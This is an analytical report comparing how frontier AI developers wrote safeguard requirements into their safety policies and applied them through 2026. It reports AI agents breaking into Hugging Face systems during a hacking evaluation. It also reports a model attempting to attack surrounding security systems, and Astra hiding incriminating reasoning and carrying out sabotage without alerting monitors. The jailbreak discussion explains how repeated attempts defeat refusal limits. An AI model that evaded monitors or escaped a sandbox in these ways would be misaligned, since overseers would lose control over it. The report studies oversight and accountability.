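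The changes to thresholds affect when those safeguards are required. In February, the higher weapons threshold covered models that could give significant help towards weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that can replace the experts needed to develop a new weapon, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. The harm now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but it may also be harder to reach because significant help is no longer enough.

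Anthropic revised the research threshold in April and July. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic would not count AI tools keeping progress steady while other sources of improvement slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without those tools. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

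The research threshold may already matter in practice, though the evidence is thin and second-hand. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (November 2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy and had been criticised for racing towards AI that can build itself. If the story refers to the research threshold, the commitment that fell due was Anthropic's own list of projects, not security at SL4.

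Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause development even where its policy didn't require it. By July, it had changed the wording to say it "would strongly consider" doing so. The company described this as a clarification, which is accurate because a developer can always be more careful than its own policy requires.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes much of what the company now plans to build, and covers security, safeguards, alignment and policy. RSP 3.0 requires Anthropic to maintain the roadmap and report on its progress, but the goals are not "hard commitments". Anthropic may change them, though it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it.

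Anthropic had reported three goals as complete by October 2026. In April, it announced that it had launched its moonshot security projects and finished an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the work under way. These were modest achievements, since a company can launch a research project without learning how to stop a state from stealing its model weights.

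The third goal, set in February, was more demanding. Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, a method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all its bug bounty participants combined, and it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026 with the automated red-teaming system that outperformed human bounty hunters. The comparison tested safeguards against biological weapons, although the goal had also named chemical weapons. Anthropic keeps the original wording of completed and altered goals on its website.

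This record supports Anthropic's view that public goals can drive progress without being binding. It is also more specific than anything the company wrote about ASL-4. But the goals have target dates instead of capability thresholds. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability six months before the relevant security project is due, Anthropic can release it without missing a goal, whereas the old policy would have required the safeguards first.

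## How did other developers write their safeguard requirements and apply them?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also had to decide how much to settle in advance. OpenAI began with a pass mark for a tier of safeguards, then replaced it with a general standard three months before it first applied that tier. Google DeepMind matches its capability levels to recommended levels of security and requires a safety case before release. xAI set numerical limits, including a maximum share of dangerous questions that its models may answer.

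### OpenAI's original pass mark

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The company would grade each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that grade was high or lower.

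OpenAI rated a model high-risk if it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and medium-risk if it could help only existing experts. If a model was high-risk before safeguards, OpenAI needed safeguards strong enough that a novice could no longer get meaningful help. The company could choose any measures that achieved this, such as training the model to refuse, removing material from its training data or limiting access to trusted users.

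The weak point in OpenAI's plan was its test, which was to run the same capability evaluations on a model with and without safeguards. A model might solve 60 per cent of a set of weapons problems without safeguards and 2 per cent with them, because it refuses the rest. The low score would not show that the model was safe, since a jailbreak might restore most of the lost ability. OpenAI promised to test the "worst known case", which should include jailbreaks its testers knew about but could not include any discovered after release. When it rewrote the framework, OpenAI called this approach "flawed".

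The security requirement was much less definite. OpenAI promised to harden its defences against theft by the time a model reached high risk. It said this "might require" restricting access to a short list of named people or running the model only in restricted environments, but it did not commit to either measure.

### The standard of April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the second grade. A model with "High" capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. The company counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't define "sufficiently".

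For each deployment, OpenAI works out how severe harm could come about and picks safeguards against each route. It then chooses how to measure each safeguard and sets an "efficacy threshold" for it to reach. There may therefore still be a pass mark, but OpenAI sets it with a particular deployment in view. OpenAI puts the evidence in a Safeguards Report, an idea it says parallels Anthropic's.

An appendix gives three example claims that such a report could make about malicious users: they can't get dangerous help from the model, monitors would stop them before they did too much harm, or OpenAI gives access only to people it can trust. The appendix suggests safeguards and tests for each claim. For example, it suggests measuring how long OpenAI takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak, but it doesn't set a maximum time. It says the examples are not a definitive list.

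*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published by AI Lab Watch, called the High standard "super vague" and pointed out that sufficiently minimising the risk sounds like the right requirement at every level of dangerous capability. The wording is that general, but the appendix gives outsiders a little more to work with. If OpenAI relies on monitoring, for instance, they can ask how many attacks the monitors miss. But the critique also found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", and the appendix doesn't resolve that.

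OpenAI made its security requirement firmer in 2025. It now "will require" a list of practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication, security staff on call around the clock and regular third-party audits. It also promises protection against both internal and external adversaries, and does not exclude staff who have access to the weights, whereas Anthropic excluded them a month later. But OpenAI lists only controls and does not name a class of attacker that its security must withstand.

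OpenAI's leaders judge whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. However, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision. In 2023, OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations and mitigations, and safety drills at least once a year. Under the 2025 text, it seeks outside tests of safeguards when it thinks a deployment warrants them, and has made the drills a lower priority.

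### Biological safeguards in 2025

OpenAI first applied the High standard to biology. In June 2025, as its models neared the threshold, it announced plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, consult outside experts and add security controls. In July, it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the product as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

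OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, including some that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Classifiers and a second, reasoning-based monitor checked its conversations for biological content, and staff could act against the accounts of people who misused it. The April appendix had listed all of these measures as examples, so OpenAI had predicted its main safeguards three months ahead and, like Anthropic, could have made them binding minimums.

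Later models received the same protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, the system card (a safety report published with a model) for one of its coding models, describes the release as having the "corresponding suite of safeguards" already used for GPT-5. Once OpenAI had chosen a set of measures for biology, it treated that set as what the High standard required, even though the framework remained as open-ended as before.

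### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company again acted as a precaution and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

At that threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to have security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting on goals its developers never intended. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. It argued that the company had therefore broken California's AI safety law, Fortune (2026) reported.

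The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as "evading the rules". The Midas Project reads OpenAI's framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards for any model that counts as High in cybersecurity, regardless of its other abilities. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a phrase Fortune (2026) quoted from the system card. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

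The disputed clause is in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. OpenAI's phrase, "in conjunction with", is in the risk column. It introduces a warning that a model with both abilities might bypass the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine control of every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. Readers would normally take the risk column as the reason and the safeguards column as the instruction, which favours the Midas Project.

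OpenAI's reading has some support in a second table, which lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research. The framework requires a misalignment safeguards report there "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any area it tracks. This presumably applies only to models that are also autonomous, since otherwise OpenAI would have had to write such a report for every model it had treated as High in biology since July 2025. But if the second table already covers models with both autonomy and High or Critical capabilities, the separate requirement in the cybersecurity row is nearly redundant unless it covers models without autonomy. The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, although OpenAI may be right about what it intended.

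Even if everyone had agreed on how to read the requirement, compliance would have been hard to check. The requirement depends on how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model, and the framework doesn't define "large-scale". Outsiders can see how widely customers use a model but not how widely staff use it, and one can be high while the other is low.

OpenAI had time to fix the clause. It had already predicted in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card that its models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". A few words added to the safeguards column would have made the clause's meaning clear before any model depended on it. Anthropic amended its footnote on insiders before activating ASL-3, whereas OpenAI left its text unchanged and published its interpretation on release. OpenAI's approach was worse for outsiders in one respect, because Anthropic's readers could at least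 compare two versions of the rule.

In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts afterwards again doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal use. The breach resembled the danger in the risk column, where a model gets past the sandbox meant to contain it.

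OpenAI disclosed the following month that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, it had suitable safeguards but had not applied them where the model was running. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on its contractor platform.

### A threshold without a safeguard standard

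OpenAI's framework is strictest, and least specific, at its "Critical" level. For each of the three areas it tracks, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It did not write that standard in April 2025, but expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI did not specify its safeguards for Critical cyber ability in time. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out this level of ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

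OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that some training and testing met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of other tasks remained on hold, as did the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

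Whether this amounted to the halt that OpenAI had promised depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If the controls it listed on 7 August were the standard, OpenAI satisfied the rule within a day and could continue any work that complied. If the standard had to be more complete, OpenAI was still writing it on 18 August, when it said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. The company could also argue that the rule applied only once it knew that Astra had reached the threshold. In any case, a developer can end such a halt by writing down whatever safeguards it considers adequate.

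The 2023 framework would have been harder to satisfy. In its hypothetical example, OpenAI forecasts critical cyber risk six months ahead and stops training the model until safeguards bring the risk down to high. The general rule would then forbid release until safeguards brought it down to medium. The 2025 framework has no such steps, but it made the critical threshold easier to reach, because a model now has to be able to break into "many" hardened critical systems instead of "all software projects".

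OpenAI installed substantial safeguards. It isolated the computers that run model-written code and restricted their access to the internet. Detectors now read a model's internal signals at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers, which is a good reason to think that OpenAI took monitoring seriously.

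OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks to test whether they would attack the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

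Oversight of the model became less reliable in another way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. The framework permits this weaker monitoring because a company can address a danger with "one or more" types of argument. OpenAI relied mainly on evidence that Astra was well aligned, but the monitors were the second layer of defence in case that evidence was wrong.

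Astra was considerably safer than Sol in these tests. However, neither announcement states what refusal or detection rate Astra had to reach, so the results cannot show that it met a standard OpenAI had set in advance.

OpenAI promised on 18 August to change its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 text was still the latest published version in November 2026. A separate document from May 2026 explains how OpenAI complies with new laws, but OpenAI (2026) said when publishing it that the framework "remains the foundation".

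The rewrite may move the checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would have applied to Astra before OpenAI discovered what the model could do.

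### Google DeepMind's security levels and safety cases

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* reports that the first edition's security and deployment measures would evolve as the company learned more.

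In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a recommended security level for each capability level, to identify where it most needed to prevent theft. It recommended security roughly equal to SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could help low-skilled people cause mass harm with CBRN weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

RAND's security levels are more precise than OpenAI's list of practices because each level is defined by the type of attacker it should stop. SL2 does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders. Google DeepMind chose it, reasoning that the poorly resourced people who posed much of the weapons risk were unlikely to break into a company with good ordinary security. Anthropic, facing a similar threshold, promised protection against organised criminals and some insiders.

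For deployment, by contrast, Google DeepMind develops safeguards for a model that reaches a critical level, tests and improves them, and then writes a safety case arguing that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the case before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. The framework doesn't specify how effective any safeguard must be, so this body has to decide what is acceptable.

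Google DeepMind also tests for signs that a model is approaching a critical level. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on difficult problems, had set off the early warning for CBRN weapons. The company had not established that the model had reached the critical level, but it treated the result as a reason to add safeguards and continued its assessment. Unlike Anthropic, it had not rewritten its framework just before the alert, having last changed it six months earlier.

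In its next revision, seven weeks later, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of the critical levels and described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also wrote that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as it had just done with Deep Think.

The current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas and a heightened security standard called Security Level 2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes both additions as improvements. It also calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. This reliance matters more for the safety case than for security, because an outside auditor could compare the company's defences with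 RAND's published benchmarks but has no similar standard for an "acceptable" risk.

### Did xAI's numbers make its requirements firmer?

xAI, which makes the Grok models, went furthest in putting figures on its safeguards. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that would apply only to future models not yet in development. It promised an updated version within three months, but took six.

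Under the August 2025 version, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", such as requests for help with weapons, and be dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. These limits are more specific than "sufficiently minimize", but xAI (2025) introduced them among thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

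According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another critique from AI Lab Watch, xAI also didn't specify whether its testers would use jailbreaks when checking the first limit. This matters because a model might score zero by refusing every plainly worded question about nerve agents, yet answer all of them for somebody who copied a jailbreak from a website.

Suppose that xAI did include jailbreaks, and that a model answered 1 in 20 attempts at random. An attacker who tried 14 phrasings of the same question would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer. After 45 attempts, which software could make in minutes, the chance would be 90 per cent. The limit would offer real protection only if xAI also noticed and blocked people who kept trying. Because the limit is an average, a model could also pass a test of 1,000 questions while answering 49 about the same pathogen.

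Comparing xAI's figure with another developer's would also be a mistake, because the tests may differ in difficulty. OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests consisted of attempts to defeat the model's protections. Astra answered 8.5 per cent of those requests, so it would have failed a limit of 5 per cent, but a much weaker model could do better on a set of ordinary questions.

In its August model card for Grok 4, xAI reported strong abilities in biology and chemistry and described filters that block requests related to biological and chemical weapons. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* therefore treated the safeguards as essential for this model. It also criticized xAI for not reporting whether Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, met the 1-in-20 limit.

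The second limit had a clearer test. Grok Code Fast 1 apparently did not meet it, but xAI wrote that the result didn't "pose serious concerns" because it did not expect wide use of the model as a general assistant. That may be reasonable for a coding tool, but the framework made no exception for such tools, and xAI introduced one only when explaining this result.

Numerical limits made xAI's requirements easier to check but no more binding. Critics could point to a missed limit, which would have been impossible if the company had promised only that its models would be "sufficiently honest". xAI still released the model. Even if it had kept to the limit, a threshold on a poorly chosen test would have given little protection.

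xAI has since replaced this document with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which it first published in December 2025 and updated on 30 June 2026. In the current version, xAI (2026) divides the behaviour it assesses into three groups: how easily people can abuse a model, harmful tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and bad uses, such as hacking.

### The requirements compared

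| Developer and case | Form of the requirement | Late change or interpretation | Who judged whether the safeguards were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (2025) | Outcome standard with illustrative measures | Replaced its pass mark three months before first applying the High standard | Company leaders, advised by an internal group |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | The same standard, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Published a narrower reading of the misalignment clause with the model | Company leaders, advised by an internal group |
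| OpenAI, Astra (2026) | A halt until it specified a Critical standard | Wrote the new requirements after it could no longer rule out the threshold | Company leaders, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Recommended security level and a safety case | None in the six months before the alert | A governance body inside the company |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | Numerical limits | Excused the model from the honesty limit after testing it | xAI |

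## What happened when hacking ability arrived without a prescribed safeguard?

Anthropic chose not to specify safeguards against hacking. Its 2023 policy included help with cyberattacks among the dangers covered by ASL-3. The 2024 rewrite moved hacking to a separate list of abilities that needed more study, and hacking was still on that list when RSP 2.2 took effect in May 2025. Less than a year later, the company had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software, but it had no rule for how to handle that model.

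### The cyber entry

Cyber operations was the only ability on the list in RSP 2.2. Anthropic defined it as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, such as by finding new ways to exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A model with this ability might need ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic thought evidence might show otherwise by the time such a model existed, because defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws. The company would keep assessing the risk "instead of prespecifying" a threshold and safeguards, and aimed to set both in a later version.

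In the meantime, the entry required very little. Anthropic would consult experts, test its models before or after release, and record notable results. It would also consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments", which means reserving some abilities for trusted users or releasing a model in stages. Anthropic could have met these terms by releasing a model to everyone and testing it a month later.

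The next version, RSP 3.0, set neither a threshold nor safeguards for hacking. Anthropic listed four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Later updates revised the weapons and research thresholds but did not add one for hacking. This may be partly because the policy defines catastrophic risk in terms of dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and most cyberattacks fall well short of that. Still, it was possible to write a threshold. OpenAI had one for critical hacking ability before its Astra model approached it, though it did not have matching safeguards.

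RSP 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the same day, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable in general, but Anthropic says it discovered the leap in hacking ability through testing. The policy's drafters may not have known how soon they would need a cyber threshold.

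### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and turn many of them into working attacks, with little human guidance. In outside testing, an early version became the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours.

The model failed a simulation of an operational technology network, the kind that controls industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulations it completed had no active defences, so these results show that it could attack small, poorly protected networks, but not that it could break into well-defended ones.

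On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, because skills that help defenders could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

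In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company went further than it had with Opus 4, which it released to the public. It restricted access and started with a small group, both of which were options in its 2025 entry. Anthropic had therefore foreseen the main safeguard at least eleven months before needing it, but had promised only to consider it.

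Besides vetting its partners, Anthropic monitored three kinds of use with probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal signals. It did not block any of these uses, because the partners needed the model for legitimate security work, but it planned to be stricter with models on general release.

| Kind of use | Example | Mythos Preview, for vetted partners | Plan for generally available models |
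|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited: harmless uses are very rare | Developing computer worms | Monitor | Block |
| High-risk dual use: some harmless uses, but serious potential harm | Developing exploits | Monitor | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use: harmless uses are common | Finding vulnerabilities | Monitor | No stated plan to block |

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted eventually to release other models of the same class. Anthropic said that to do so it would need to "make progress" on safeguards that detect and block a model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine them first on a less risky Opus model. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted this passage on his blog, thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

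From the condition and the table, outsiders can learn what kind of safeguard to expect and roughly what it should block, but not how often it must succeed or how long it should withstand a skilled attacker. A safeguard that stopped 60 per cent of attempts to develop exploits would improve on one that stopped 40 per cent, but few people would want to rely on it when releasing Mythos Preview.

### From restriction to general release in nine weeks

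On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, and it passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave a companion model with some safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

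Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". This fits the condition Anthropic had set in April, but it doesn't show how much the safeguards had improved. They might have become much better in nine weeks, or Anthropic might have become more willing to accept the remaining risk. A pass mark published in April would have helped outsiders tell the difference.

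Some users also objected to how Anthropic had disclosed one safeguard, which silently downgraded the model. The company had described it deep inside a 319-page system card. After a backlash from researchers and others, Anthropic agreed to be more transparent, Fortune reported.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

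According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, calling it "relatively simple". The company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the same capability and that defenders used it every day.

This defence is good if the safeguards only had to stop Fable 5 from giving attackers more help than they could get elsewhere, because a jailbreak that unlocked a common ability would then matter little. It fails if they had to stop Fable 5 from giving attackers any serious help, regardless of what GPT-5.5 could do. Anthropic's policy had addressed which standard applied to weapons but not to hacking, so neither side could cite a written standard.

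The government did not offer a clearer test. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had asked that any government power to block unsafe deployments follow a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and outsiders might have asked the same of Anthropic's own decision that Fable 5 was ready.

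When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, some routine requests, including coding and debugging, went to the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). In its April plan, Anthropic had expected to block prohibited uses and most high-risk ones, but it had not mentioned this drawback for honest users. The extra caution may have been necessary, or Anthropic may have accepted it to get the model back on sale.

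### What the restrictions became

Anthropic has since turned April's emergency measures into a regular way of selling its models. Its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, while security teams and biologists can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. In RSP 2.2, the company had promised only to consider such tiered access.

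Customers who use Mythos models must also, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so it can monitor for misuse. This restores the 30-day minimum that Anthropic dropped from the ASL-3 standard, but only for its most sensitive models. The requirement is a condition of sale, so Anthropic can change it without amending its safety policy. Anthropic already exempts some security customers whose earlier terms allowed zero data retention.

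Outsiders can also learn little about the strength of the safeguards from the test scores on the product page. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability, and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards switched off. The page has no score for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, so readers cannot tell how much of the hacking ability available to vetted defenders is also available to everyone else.

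### The pauses of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced two separate delays in the same essay, and some news reports treated them as one. The first was a pause on the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. The pause would last until the company could improve the classifiers. The second was a limit Anthropic had placed on its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

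In the other delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining a new model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

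| Delay | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard for more capable models | When the classifiers have improved |
| Training of the next model | Security for its weights and the quality of its alignment | In January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |

Anthropic appears to have taken both problems seriously. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also withheld products it could have sold, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not object.

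But the public still cannot tell when either delay should end. Amodei's wording implies that Anthropic has a standard for its misuse classifiers and has judged them against it. The company could publish at least part of that standard, such as the share of known jailbreaks that the classifiers must block. It published comparable results for its biological weapons safeguards in 2025, so a need for secrecy is unlikely to be the only reason it hasn't done so here. Without a published figure, Anthropic could resume releases after either a large or a small improvement and still be consistent with what it has announced.

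Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a similar complaint about an earlier round of pauses. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged Anthropic's record mixed, since it sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because others force it to.

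The events of 2026 support that judgement. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative, and added safeguards to Fable 5 after the government had blocked it. The company was cautious without a written rule, and a rule written in 2025 might have required less than it chose to do in April. However, the lack of a rule also let it lift the restriction in June based on its own confidence. The ASL-3 threshold named chemical weapons, so critics of those safeguards could point out that Opus 4 had no new guards against them, but critics of Fable 5 had no such text to judge the model against.

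Amodei now wants the law to work more like an if-then commitment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one proposal in the essay would bar developers from training or releasing a model beyond certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. To apply that to hacking, lawmakers would have to define both the threshold and the improvement, which Anthropic has put off doing in its own policy since 2024.

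Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models, Johnson reported. If that access includes the internal standard for misuse classifiers, the evaluators could check whether the classifiers meet it before Anthropic resumes general releases.

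## Who can change a safeguard requirement, and what limits a late change?

A frontier developer can amend its safety policy at any time by following its own amendment procedure. Anthropic's procedure specified who had to approve the May 2025 amendment on insiders, but set no waiting period before the company could rely on it. California has since made large developers legally responsible for following their own frameworks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither state prohibits a developer from weakening a safeguard requirement just before it would have to meet it.

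### How Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the steps for an amendment:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it.
2. The company consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. The board of directors approves it.
4. The company publishes the new version before the change takes effect, and records the differences in a changelog.

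When Obsolete asked in May 2025 what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could withdraw it without public scrutiny, a spokesperson objected to the idea that the policy "can be updated at any time" and pointed to this "defined process". The process limits who can make a change, but it barely limits when. The policy set no minimum notice period, so a new version could take effect an hour after it was published. Since February 2026, Anthropic has only had to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it no longer has to give any advance notice.

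The two officers who propose amendments also decide whether the company's safeguards meet the policy. If they find a shortfall, they can improve the safeguards or ask the board to relax the requirement, and only the board can refuse. The Trust's advice is not binding. Its main leverage is its power to appoint directors, which Anthropic was apparently slow to implement. Obsolete noted that the Trust was supposed to have chosen three of five directors by November 2024, yet the company's website still listed only four directors in May 2025.

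The Trust gained some direct powers on 29 April 2026. Anthropic must now brief it regularly, get its approval for the choice of external reviewers, and commission an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if the Trust asks. A review is also required without a request if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its redactions would prevent an outside researcher from judging the conclusions. Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, and Techkoll's summary leaves open whether that part was this threshold. If it was, the rule already applies to the company's next heavily redacted report.

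Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its reviewers cannot have close personal ties to company staff. The reviewers see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, and they may publish their criticisms if they protect confidential details.

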